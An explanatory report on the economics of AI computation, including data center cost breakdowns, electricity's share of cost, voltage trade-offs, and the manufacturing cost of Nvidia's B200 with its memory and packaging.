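# How much cheaper AI computation can get after chips stop becoming more energy efficient

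## What sets the price of AI computation, and what can still change after an efficiency plateau?

AI computation is the arithmetic computers do to train and run AI models. Most of it takes place on accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the best known. Companies install accelerators by the tens of thousands in data centers, and the cost of buying, housing and powering them largely sets the price of computation.

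The price of AI computation has fallen for decades, mainly because each generation of chips does more work than the one before. Much of that gain has come with better energy efficiency, which means more arithmetic from the same electricity. Efficiency cannot improve forever, but if it stopped improving, computation could still get cheaper through lower manufacturing costs, thinner profit margins, chips that large users design for themselves, longer service lives or bigger production runs. How much these changes could lower the price depends on what makes up the price.

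### Operations, watts and dollars

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the usual yardstick, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to the hardware tables of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and its hardware. A speed means little without its number format, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less energy. These speeds are also peaks taken from specification sheets, and training runs typically reach between 20% and 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

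Energy efficiency is speed divided by power, or FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals operations per joule. Dividing the H100's speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s by its rated power of 700 watts gives about 1.4 trillion operations per joule.

FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Most published trends divide a chip's speed by its purchase price, but people also use the term for computation per dollar of total cost of ownership. This is the cost that a company running a data center cares about, and it also includes networking, buildings, land, electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and the cost of capital.

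To add one-off purchases to yearly bills, analysts multiply the price of each purchase by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that the asset must earn each year to repay the money with interest over its life. Epoch AI's cost model of a large American data center uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A dollar spent on servers therefore counts as 24 cents a year. Purchases and bills together come to $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment that the site can power, which is an annual cost per watt of $8.50.

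### Why energy efficiency has driven the price

A chip's speed in operations per second equals its power draw times its operations per joule. Power is hard to add. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Academies, 2011) explains that all the electricity entering a chip leaves it as heat, which the cooling system has to remove as fast as it arrives. Chip designers could mostly ignore this under Dennard scaling, when smaller transistors used proportionally less power and a chip could hold more of them without running hotter. That pattern broke down in the 2000s. *Power Wall* (Bose, 2011) describes how the limits of affordable power delivery and heat removal then began to hold back performance. A chip with a fixed power limit can get faster only by doing more operations per joule.

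Chips' power budgets have risen. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, is about seven times as fast on 16-bit numbers as the A100, from 2020. It is roughly three times as energy-efficient, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The remaining factor of more than two came from drawing more power, which better cooling made possible. Unlike an efficiency gain, drawing more power per chip reduces the number of chips a data center can run on a given power supply.

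The same constraint therefore applies to the whole site, because its grid connection, substation and cooling plant can support only a limited number of watts. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that "every data center is power-constrained" and that customers choose hardware on performance per watt, according to a transcript from VectorShift. Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress this, since it sells efficient chips at high prices, but the arithmetic behind the point is sound.

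Making chips more energy efficient lowers every part of the cost of computation, and the saving on electricity is the smaller part of the effect. Suppose a new chip does twice as many operations per joule as the old one, at the same power and the same price. Each operation then needs half the electricity, and its share of the cost of the chip, the building, the substation and the staff also halves. None of the other ways of cutting the price can lower all of these costs at once.

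### The cost of a joule

This reasoning fits into one line. Computation per dollar is operations divided by dollars. Divide both by the joules that the equipment uses, and the result is:

FLOP per dollar = operations per joule ÷ all-in cost per joule used

The "all-in cost" of a joule is much more than its electricity. It is the whole yearly cost of ownership spread over the energy that the computing equipment consumes in the year:

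all-in cost per joule used = annual cost per watt ÷ (seconds in a year × utilization)

Utilization here is the average share of its power capacity that the site draws, which is 71% in Epoch's model. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each watt of capacity delivers about 22.4 million joules a year. Spreading $8.50 over those joules gives 38 cents per million joules. If the equipment did, for illustration, a trillion operations per joule, a dollar would buy about 2.6 × 10^18 operations.

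Both numbers in the division have to cover the same equipment. The joules in Epoch's model power whole servers and their network, so the operations per joule must also be for the whole system, which gets fewer than the accelerator's own rating suggests. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centers. For the same reason, it makes sense to count the operations that programs actually perform, not the theoretical peak. These choices don't change the logic as long as they stay the same throughout.

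An efficiency plateau is the point after which FLOP per watt no longer improves. From then on, computation gets cheaper only if the all-in cost of a joule falls. Raising utilization from 71% to 100% would lower that cost by at most a factor of 1.4, and no real site runs at full capacity all year. With utilization held constant, the cost of a joule depends only on the annual cost per watt. Cheaper chips, buildings or loans therefore help only to the extent that they lower the cost of each watt of working equipment.

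After a plateau, a chip that is twice as fast and draws twice the power is an improvement only if it costs less than twice as much, because two of the old chips would do the same work on the same electricity. Such a chip could still save money by lowering the cost per watt, for instance by getting more watts of useful work out of each square centimeter of silicon.

*Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) draws a related distinction between "better" hardware, which provides more FLOP/s for the same price, and "cheaper" hardware, which provides the same FLOP/s for a lower price. Heim expects hardware to get better first and cheaper later. While designs keep improving, each one is soon out of date, so producers have only a short time to recover its development costs through sales. Once designs settle down, producers can spread those costs over many more units and focus on lowering production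 costs. Heim also cites a breakdown by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which the "cheaper" part amounts to roughly a factor of eight.

The H100 is a small example of hardware getting cheaper without getting better. Epoch AI estimates that it sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Its speed and power draw did not change, so a buyer in 2025 got about 15% more computation per dollar spent on the chip, before adjusting for inflation. Prices could still fall this way after an efficiency plateau, but the H100's price fell while a more efficient generation was arriving to compete with it. Without a successor, there might have been less pressure to cut the price.

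A fall in chip prices also does not carry over in full to the price of computation. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, such as land, the building, and electrical and cooling equipment. Even if accelerators took up the whole hardware budget, which they do not, halving their price would cut the capital cost by only about a third. FLOP per dollar spent on chips would double, but FLOP per dollar of capital cost would rise by around half at best, and the owner would still have running costs to pay.

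### How fast the price has fallen

The most direct recent measurement is Epoch AI's analysis of how much computing speed buyers of 24 types of accelerator got per dollar from early 2023 to late 2025. For each quarter, Epoch multiplied each chip's speed by the number sold, added up the results and divided by the total spent on the chips, in constant 2025 dollars. It defined speed as peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. This puts chips with different number formats on a common scale, so a chip that doubles its operations per second only by halving the bits in each number shows no gain.

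On a trend line through the 12 quarters, performance per dollar spent on chips rises by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years.

Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, took over most new spending. The series is short and uneven, so the fitted rate deserves little weight as a forecast. Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of the series to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end. Those two values imply growth of about 40% a year, which is inside Epoch's interval but well below 49%.

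Epoch's average can also change when spending shifts between vendors, even if the technology stays the same. Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their suppliers.

FLOP/s per dollar has grown more slowly over longer periods. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that it doubled every 2.46 years, or about 33% a year. The institute's 2026 overview gives a similar figure, a doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Three years of data are too few to tell whether the recent 49% reflects a real acceleration or a period that happened to end just after a strong new generation of chips arrived.

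Epoch's 2023 study estimated that, for chips used in machine learning, FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years and FLOP per watt every 3.0 years, or growth of about 39% and 26% a year. Dividing 1.39 by 1.26 gives 1.10, so FLOP per dollar grew by about 10% a year relative to FLOP per watt. That 10% is not necessarily the yearly contribution of everything other than energy efficiency, and it may not continue after a plateau.

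The data don't support that reading. The study's 90% range for the doubling time of price-performance is 1.6 to 2.91 years, and for efficiency it is 2.7 to 3.3 years. Pairing the slowest price trend with the fastest efficiency trend gives a gap of about −2% a year, and the opposite pairing gives 25% a year. Those combinations are extreme, but they show that the gap may be close to zero.

The inputs also have problems. Epoch had prices for 33 chips and power figures for 43, so the two trends describe different samples. Both use 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the specialized circuits for shorter numbers that perform most of the computation in modern AI. The power figures are ratings that manufacturers set as a guide for cooling, each with its own safety margin, rather than measured consumption. For chips that companies only rent out, Epoch estimated prices from cloud rental rates, assuming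 a 40% profit margin.

Newer figures also leave the size of the gap uncertain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for that rate. The 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29%, so the two rates cannot both be right. Compared with the 49% trend in price-performance, 40% growth in energy efficiency leaves a gap of about 6% a year, and 29% growth leaves about 16%. If price-performance grew by 40%, as the end points suggest, the higher efficiency rate leaves no gap.

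The same overview also states that the watts consumed per dollar of chip spending have stayed roughly flat, because efficiency and price-performance improved at about the same pace. The safest reading seems to be that nearly all the progress in price-performance has come from energy efficiency, which gives little reason to expect prices to keep falling at the old rate after a plateau.

Even a precise estimate of the gap would be a poor guide to what happens after a plateau. It would reflect only how the price of a chip changed relative to its rated power, without separating the effects of manufacturing costs, profit margins and the growing power draw of each chip. It would also leave out the rest of the data center. Moreover, the gap arose while efficiency was improving. Denser transistors and designs specialized for AI raise both operations per joule and operations per dollar, so subtracting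 one trend from the other does not separate their causes. A plateau might slow some of the gains not attributed to efficiency, or speed some up if Heim is right that stable designs allow costs to come down.

### The plateau as a premise

Nobody knows when a plateau will arrive. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least energy that conventional chips must lose in switching transistors and charging wires, and puts the likely limit at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. That estimate could be off by about a factor of five in either direction, and it does not cover radically different technologies such as reversible computing, which would recover much of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat.

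The plateau is therefore an assumption. It could come near that limit, or long before it if the next step in efficiency would cost more to develop than it would save. After that, the price of computation depends on how far the cost per watt can fall from its level at the plateau. Today's cost structure is the natural starting point for estimating this, though the mix of costs may be different by then.

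AI systems could still do more useful work per operation after FLOP per watt plateaus, because useful work also depends on memory and the links between chips. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better software could also get more out of each operation. These gains would come on top of any fall in the price of each operation.

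The identity also limits how far the price of computation can fall, because the all-in cost of a joule cannot be lower than the cost of the electricity that supplies it. Ho and colleagues conclude that as long as power remains expensive, a cap on efficiency also caps how much computation a fixed budget can buy, however cheap the hardware becomes.

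## How much of the cost is energy, and what floor does it set?

Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large American AI data center. The other 93% could in principle shrink after chips stop becoming more energy efficient, but a good part of it pays for buildings, cooling plant and substations, which the owner needs for every watt of equipment, however little that equipment costs. If electricity were the only cost left, computation would be about 14 times cheaper than today. With today's building and cooling costs included, the limit is closer to 3 times cheaper.

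### Where $8.5 million per megawatt goes

Epoch AI's cost model describes a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned by an American hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centers, such as Microsoft or Google). The equipment is Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, each of which links 72 GPUs. The total of $8.5 million per megawatt a year replaced an earlier estimate of $10.8 million, which was for a 100 MW site with H100 servers. Epoch changed the size of the site, the type of server and several prices at the same time, so the 21% drop doesn't show how much any one of them mattered, or whether each watt of hardware is getting cheaper.

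Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the headline results for the newer model: $38 billion in upfront spending, $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses, and servers at 60% of the total. These figures and the capital recovery factors of 0.24 for hardware and 0.13 for buildings are enough to calculate the main cost items.

Servers account for 60% of the $8.5 billion a year, or $5.1 billion. Dividing that by 0.24 gives a purchase price of about $21 billion. That leaves about $17 billion of upfront spending and $2.5 billion of yearly cost to split between the network and the facility. The only split that fits both totals puts about $3 billion of the upfront spending into the network and $14 billion into the facility.

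| Cost line | Paid up front | Cost per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Building, cooling, substations, outside cabling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | – | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, land, water | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | 100% |

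The headline figures are rounded, so the split between networking and facility costs is approximate, and either upfront cost could be off by a billion dollars or more.

Epoch took server and network prices from estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips. Construction costs come from an industry index, plus 7–10% for liquid cooling. Epoch set sales tax at zero because most states exempt data center equipment. The total cost depends heavily on how many years the servers last.

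### The electricity bill

One megawatt of computing equipment running at 71% of its capacity uses about 6,220 megawatt-hours a year. The site has to buy more than that to cover cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Power usage effectiveness measures this overhead as the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch uses a value of 1.14, so the site buys about 7,090 megawatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of industrial prices weighted toward states with many data center projects, the electricity costs about $591,000 a year per megawatt of computing equipment.

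Electricity costs 2.6 cents for every million joules that the computing equipment uses, out of an all-in cost of 38 cents. The overhead is now so small that eliminating it completely would save a site's owner about $73,000 per megawatt a year, less than 1% of the total cost.

Utilization and the price of power matter more. Fazal (2026), in *1 GW AI Data Center Electricity Consumption and Cost*, estimates the annual electricity bill for a one-gigawatt site at about $876 million. That is almost 50% above Epoch's figure, entirely because Fazal assumes the site draws its full gigawatt every hour of the year and pays about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using the larger bill in Epoch's model would raise electricity's share to 10%.

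### Other estimates of the energy share

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, independently estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that a 1 GW AI campus has a capital cost of about $41 billion, close to Epoch's $38 billion.

The two figures are further apart than they look, because Van Nieuwerburgh's is per gigawatt drawn by the whole campus, while Epoch's is per gigawatt of computing equipment alone. Van Nieuwerburgh's example is a 200 MW campus that costs $8.2 billion and supports 166.7 MW of equipment, which is $49 billion per gigawatt of equipment.

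Most of the gap is in the hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about $34 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment and Epoch's about $24 billion, perhaps partly because Van Nieuwerburgh's racks are the newer GB300 model. The two are fairly close on buildings and power infrastructure, at $16 billion and $14 billion.

If we replace Epoch's capital costs with Van Nieuwerburgh's and keep Epoch's recovery factors, electricity price, utilization and other running costs, the yearly total is about $11 million per megawatt. Electricity is just under 6% of that.

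According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the investment research firm Bernstein estimates that a single GB200 rack costs $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is physical infrastructure. If the rack drew 142 kW, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the newer GB300 version, electricity would be about 7% of its yearly cost. From the rack cost, Bernstein calculates a total of $35 billion per gigawatt, well below the $50–60 billion Nvidia has given. Electricity would be an even smaller share on Nvidia's figure.

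The consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA) also argues that energy "may be a relatively small factor" in data center economics, but doesn't give its share of the cost. CRA (2025) puts the capital cost of a hyperscale data center at about $12 million per megawatt, which is so far below the other estimates that it presumably leaves out the servers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled data center costs in different countries and found that doubling electricity prices would cost an American facility less than opening a year late would. Carnegie thanks Amelia Michael, who co-wrote Epoch's analysis, in its full report, so the two analyses may share some inputs.

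Electricity is therefore somewhere between 5% and 10% of the cost of computation in the United States. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about hardware costs, so the electricity bill in dollars is easier to estimate than its share of the total cost.

### From one floor to another

If chips, buildings, staff and loans were all free, the yearly cost per megawatt would fall from $8.5 million to the $0.59 million spent on electricity, and computation would be about 14 times cheaper. That $0.59 million is the electricity floor, which only cheaper power could lower.

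Cheaper chip production would not make buildings and substations free, though. The transformers have to handle the same current, and the cooling plant has to remove the same heat, whether the servers cost $20 billion or $2 billion. These costs depend on power draw, which rises with the amount of computation once chips stop becoming more energy efficient.

The facility's $1.8 million and the electricity together come to about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, which limits the fall in price to a factor of 3.6. Including the remaining running costs raises the total to $2.7 million and lowers the limit to a factor of 3.1. The actual limit is probably between the two, because property tax and maintenance depend partly on the value of the hardware and would fall with it.

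If hardware were free, the all-in cost per million joules would fall from 38 cents to 12. At a trillion operations per joule, a dollar would then buy about 8 × 10^18 operations, up from 2.6 × 10^18.

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures give a slightly higher limit, a factor of about 3.7, but only because the hardware costs more to begin with. Removing the hardware leaves a cost of about $3 million per megawatt a year, slightly more than with Epoch's numbers.

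The power-related floor is much less fixed than the electricity floor because it depends on construction prices, which vary a lot between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* estimates that a 400 MW data center costs about $4 billion to build in the United States and $2.4 billion in China, before any hardware. If American construction costs fell by the same 40%, the facility line would drop to about $1.1 million per megawatt and the limit with free hardware would rise from 3.1 to 4.3, compared with 4.0 if electricity were free instead.

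Construction costs in the United States, however, have risen recently. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, reports that land, labor, transformers and permitting are all getting more expensive. A rush to build probably explains some of the increase, and transformer shortages tend to end eventually. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that the power-related part of the cost will fall soon.

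If hardware became very cheap, companies might house it in simpler buildings. A company that puts $24 billion of equipment in a building has good reason to pay for backup generators and spare cooling, but an occasional outage would matter less if the equipment cost a tenth as much. The cost estimates above don't allow for this, so a floor based on today's buildings may be somewhat too high.

### What happens to the energy share as hardware gets cheaper

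The next table uses Epoch's model and lowers only the yearly cost of servers and networking, which together come to $5.8 million per megawatt.

| Hardware cost, relative to today | Total per megawatt a year | Computation is cheaper by a factor of | Electricity's share | Electricity and facility together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's cost | $8.5 million | 1.0 | 7% | 28% |
| One half | $5.6 million | 1.5 | 11% | 43% |
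| One quarter | $4.2 million | 2.0 | 14% | 58% |
| One tenth | $3.3 million | 2.6 | 18% | 73% |
| Free | $2.7 million | 3.1 | 22% | 89% |

Each further cut in hardware costs yields a smaller gain in computation per dollar. The first halving gives about 50% more, and the second adds about 35%. Going from a tenth of today's hardware cost to zero would add only about 20%.

Electricity never becomes the main cost in this table. Even with free hardware, it is only 22% of the total, because the building and its equipment cost three times as much per year as the electricity. Computation can end up costing little more than its electricity only if data centers get much cheaper, as well as the hardware in them.

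At today's hardware prices, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $71,000 per megawatt a year, or 0.8%, to the total cost of computation. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that cost by 7%, or by 22% if hardware were free.

The price of electricity affects the electricity-only limit much more than the limit that includes the facility. Halving the price moves the electricity-only limit from a 14-fold reduction in today's total cost to a 29-fold reduction, while doubling it moves the limit to 7-fold. The limit that includes the facility moves only from 3.1-fold to 3.5-fold or 2.6-fold. Location still matters for companies that provide the building and power but not the servers. The consulting firm McKinsey modeled a 100 MW AI data center without its computing hardware and found that electricity prices and cooling needs explain the cost differences between countries.

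Even with cheap hardware, running a data center only when power is cheap, for example around midday in a sunny region, wouldn't save money on these numbers. A site that ran for half as many hours would need twice the building, cooling and staff to do the same work, which adds about $2.1 million for each megawatt of today's capacity. It could save at most its whole electricity bill of $0.59 million. The plan would make sense only if the facility also became several times cheaper.

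### Buying efficiency with cheap silicon

So far the calculation has treated operations per joule as fixed. But the owner can raise that number, even without better transistors, by buying more chips and running each one more slowly.

A chip computes by charging and discharging wires and transistor gates. In the model by Ho and colleagues, the energy lost in a wire each time is *CV*², where *C* is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and *V* is the supply voltage. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage by 20% cuts the energy by 36%. But transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, and over part of their voltage range, the maximum clock speed falls roughly in proportion to the voltage.

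The same effect shows up in ordinary computers. Nvidia has sold some of the same chips in desktop and laptop graphics cards. The laptop versions run slower and at lower power, and they do more work per joule.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the cost divides between hardware and power. Let *H* be the yearly cost of hardware and *P* the yearly cost of everything that follows watts, both at the present voltage. Let *v* be the new voltage as a fraction of the present one. Doing the same work at lower voltage takes 1/*v* times as much hardware, because each chip is slower, but only *v*² times as much power and cooling. The cost of the work is then:

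cost = *H*/*v* + *P* × *v*²

With *H* at $5.8 million and *P* at $2.7 million per megawatt, a 20% cut in voltage raises the cost from $8.5 million to about $9.0 million, because the extra chips cost more than the power saved. If hardware were a quarter of today's price, the same cut would lower the cost from $4.2 million to $3.5 million.

The cheapest voltage satisfies *v*³ = *H*/(2*P*). At today's prices, *v* is within a few percent of 1, so owners have little reason to slow their chips down. The formula is so simple that this close match is probably luck, but it is hard to dispute that cheaper hardware lowers the best voltage. If hardware cost a quarter of what it does now, the best voltage would be about 35% lower, operations per joule would more than double, and computation would be about 2.5 times cheaper than today, compared with the factor of 2 in the table above.

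Whether this trade is possible depends on what "plateau" means. If it means that FLOP per watt never rises again, the trade is ruled out by definition. More likely, the technology would stop improving but designers could still choose the voltage. Cheaper chips would then bring some extra efficiency, and the cost floor set by power would fall too.

Extra silicon can also save energy without any change in voltage. Longer wires lose more energy, so when chip area is cheap and plentiful, designers can put more memory right beside the arithmetic circuits to shorten the distance data travels.

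### What limits the trade

The formula leaves out the limit that real transistors put on lowering the voltage. Each transistor has a threshold voltage below which it barely turns on, and near that threshold, speed falls much faster than voltage does. Transistors also leak a little current when they are not switching. A slower chip takes longer to finish each operation, so it leaks more energy per operation. Below some voltage, the extra leakage is larger than the saving in switching energy, so lowering the voltage further increases the total energy per operation.

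Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could reach about 200 times the H100's efficiency, allowing for supply voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The energy lost in wires scales with the square of voltage, so it varies by a factor of 36 across that range. Their estimate therefore already includes some of the gain from running at low voltage, and adding that gain on top would count part of it twice. They leave for further work how feasible lower voltages are and how much static power, which includes leakage, matters.

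GPUs use only about 40% of a data center's power, according to Epoch AI. The rest goes to other processors, storage, network switches, cooling and losses, which this trade barely affects. If GPUs ran at 20% lower voltage, they would use 36% less energy per operation, but the whole data center would use only about 14% less if everything else used the same energy per operation as before. The stacked memory chips beside the processor in the GPU package have their own voltage, so they may not benefit either.

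Suppose voltage could fall by at most 30% and hardware were free. If the lower voltage reduced all of the site's power use, the limit on cost reduction would rise from a factor of 3.1 to about 6.4. If it reduced only the GPUs' 40% share, the limit would rise to about 4.0.

Using more chips has other drawbacks that the formula accounts for only roughly. Each extra accelerator usually comes with its own memory, and a slower one needs less memory bandwidth, so a buyer might pay for memory that sits partly idle. Splitting a program across more chips also requires more communication between them, which takes energy and time. Using more chips at lower speed works best if manufacturers sell a cheap chip designed to run slowly. Running today's expensive accelerators at reduced speed would capture only part of the gain.

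### Bitcoin mining as a partial test

Bitcoin mining is closer to the bottom rows of the table. A mining machine repeats one short calculation, needs hardly any memory or networking, and works in a fairly basic building. Electricity is therefore a much larger share of a miner's costs than of an AI company's.

The formula predicts that miners should run their chips slower and at lower voltage than AI companies do. For example, if power and buildings made up two-thirds of a miner's cost at some starting voltage, lowering the voltage by about 37% would minimize total cost. Miners roughly do this. Many mining machines have low-power modes that give up speed for efficiency, and owners use them when electricity is expensive compared with what mining earns.

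Prices of mining machines are much less useful for estimating how large the effect would be for AI. They rise and fall with the price of Bitcoin, so a low price may only reflect a bad year for mining. Newer machines have also used both better transistors and lower voltages, and the two gains are hard to separate. And because mining moves almost no data, it leaves out data movement, the part of AI's energy use that is hardest to reduce by slowing the processor down.

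## What does an AI chip cost to make, and why is most of that memory and packaging?

Moving data takes a lot of energy, and the hardware for it is also expensive to make. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and the dies that do its arithmetic account for only $900 of that. Most of the rest is for memory and the package that joins the memory to the processor.

### How an accelerator goes together

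Chip manufacturers print circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cut it into rectangular dies. Nvidia's B200 has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produces them with its 4NP process. Each die measures about 800 mm², close to the largest area the printing equipment can expose at once, so Nvidia needed a second die to add more silicon.

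Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die that manages traffic to the processor, with tiny vertical wires running through all of them. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume.

TSMC joins the logic dies and memory stacks using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The older version places them side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, explained that these interposers were reaching their maximum size. The B200 therefore uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges connect the dies across a layer of cheaper organic material. The finished package goes onto a circuit board with power-delivery parts to form a module ready for a server.

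### What a B200 costs

The breakdown comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last line before the total is the total minus the other four lines.

| Part of the cost | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|
| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 |
| Logic dies | $900 |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly, testing | about $500 |
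| Total | $6,400 |

Suppliers publish few of these prices, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range, then repeatedly drew values from the ranges and added up the cost. The range for HBM was $14 to $17 per gigabyte. Epoch assumed that a wafer of logic dies costs $17,000 and that 40% to 70% of the dies work.

Epoch estimated the packaging cost by taking TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, estimating how much of it came from CoWoS and how much of that came from Nvidia, and dividing the result by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia's share is the weak step, because analysts report shares of packaging capacity, not revenue. A later Epoch AI dataset lists a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, which would be consistent with $1,100 per package if each wafer yielded about 15 good packages. At that price, a packaging wafer costs about as much as a wafer of logic dies, even though its silicon contains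 only wiring.

The $6,400 excludes research and development, software, networking, the rest of the server and Nvidia's profit. It includes the profits of Nvidia's suppliers, because Epoch counted what Nvidia pays for memory and packaging, not what SK hynix and TSMC spend to produce them.

Manufacturing the chips accounts for a small share of a data center's cost. A rack of 72 GPUs draws 142 kW, so a gigawatt of equipment holds about 500,000 GPUs. Making that many B200s would cost $3.2 billion, while servers cost $21 billion in Epoch's data center model. Multiplying $3.2 billion by the capital recovery factor of 0.24 gives almost $0.8 billion a year, or 9% of the total cost of computation. If manufacturing were free and Nvidia cut its prices only by the amount it saved, computation would be 9% cheaper.

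Comparing the H200 with the newer B200 gives some idea of how fast manufacturing costs fall. Epoch estimates that the H200, which has one logic die and 141 GB of HBM, costs $3,480 to make. The B200 costs 1.8 times as much to make and is about 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so the manufacturing cost per unit of speed fell by only about a fifth.

### Memory's growing share

The B200's cost breakdown is fairly typical. Across all the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

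These shares are uncertain. If every component's cost were at an unfavorable extreme, memory's share could have been as high as 62% at the start or as low as 54% at the end, so it might not have risen. That seems unlikely, because the amount of memory per chip went up from 80 GB in Nvidia's H100 to 192 GB in the B200 and 288 GB in the B300, which made up most of Nvidia's late-2025 production.

Memory's industry-wide share of cost, 63%, is higher than the B200's 45% partly because it includes memory lost in failed packages. About three-quarters of the B200's $1,000 loss from failed packages is HBM. Counting that HBM as memory raises the B200's share to 57%.

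### Why a gigabyte of HBM costs more

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs, to store the same amount of data. A Micron engineer explained why at a chip conference in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. A memory die is divided into banks, blocks of cells that it can read independently. A die of HBM4, the newest generation, has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die. Reading so many banks at once takes extra area for data paths, power lines and the vertical wires.

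In return, one die of HBM3E, the previous generation, can supply 256 gigabytes per second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die. Micron expects the area penalty to keep growing as HBM gets faster, and sees no way to eliminate it without giving up performance.

Stacking memory chips adds to the cost because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of working once in place, for example, only about 89% of 12-layer stacks would work. Each stack also needs a base die, which adds cost but no capacity.

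The extra area also raises HBM's price because the same wafer could have made three times as many gigabytes of DDR5. Even if stacking were free, HBM would have to sell for three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to earn the same revenue from the wafer. Tom's Hardware puts the actual price ratio at about five, though it has been falling as ordinary memory becomes more expensive.

### What a failed package wastes

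TSMC can test logic dies before packaging them, and memory makers can test their stacks, but nobody can test the complete package until the parts are permanently attached. If a connection fails, two good logic dies and eight good memory stacks are lost.

Epoch therefore divides the cost of the dies and memory by the packaging yield, the share of packages that work. For the B200, these parts cost $2,900 + $900 = $3,800. Epoch's range for the yield is 65% to 95%. At 65%, each working package uses $3,800 ÷ 0.65 ≈ $5,850 of parts, so failures add about $2,050 to its cost. At 95%, it uses $4,000 of parts, and failures add $200.

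| Packaging yield | Cost of failures | Total cost of a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $2,050 | $7,450 |
| 79% (implied by Epoch's $1,000) | $1,000 | $6,400 |
| 95% | $200 | $5,600 |

Raising the yield from 65% to 95% lowers the total cost by 25%, even if component prices stay the same. Starting from Epoch's central estimate, the saving is closer to 12%. The saving might be slightly larger, because TSMC could charge less per good package if it had to process fewer bad ones. Epoch's range of $420 to $1,700 for the cost of failures corresponds to yields of about 90% to 69%.

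Much of this saving may already have happened. The simpler CoWoS-S process has yields of 95–99%, according to Epoch. CoWoS-L yields started lower, but Nvidia fixed Blackwell's main problem by late 2024, and yields kept improving through 2025.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Epoch's figure of $15 per gigabyte is now out of date. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63% in the second and 13–18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. The research firm TrendForce expects another 10–15% in the fourth (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Together these increases would roughly quadruple the price in a year.

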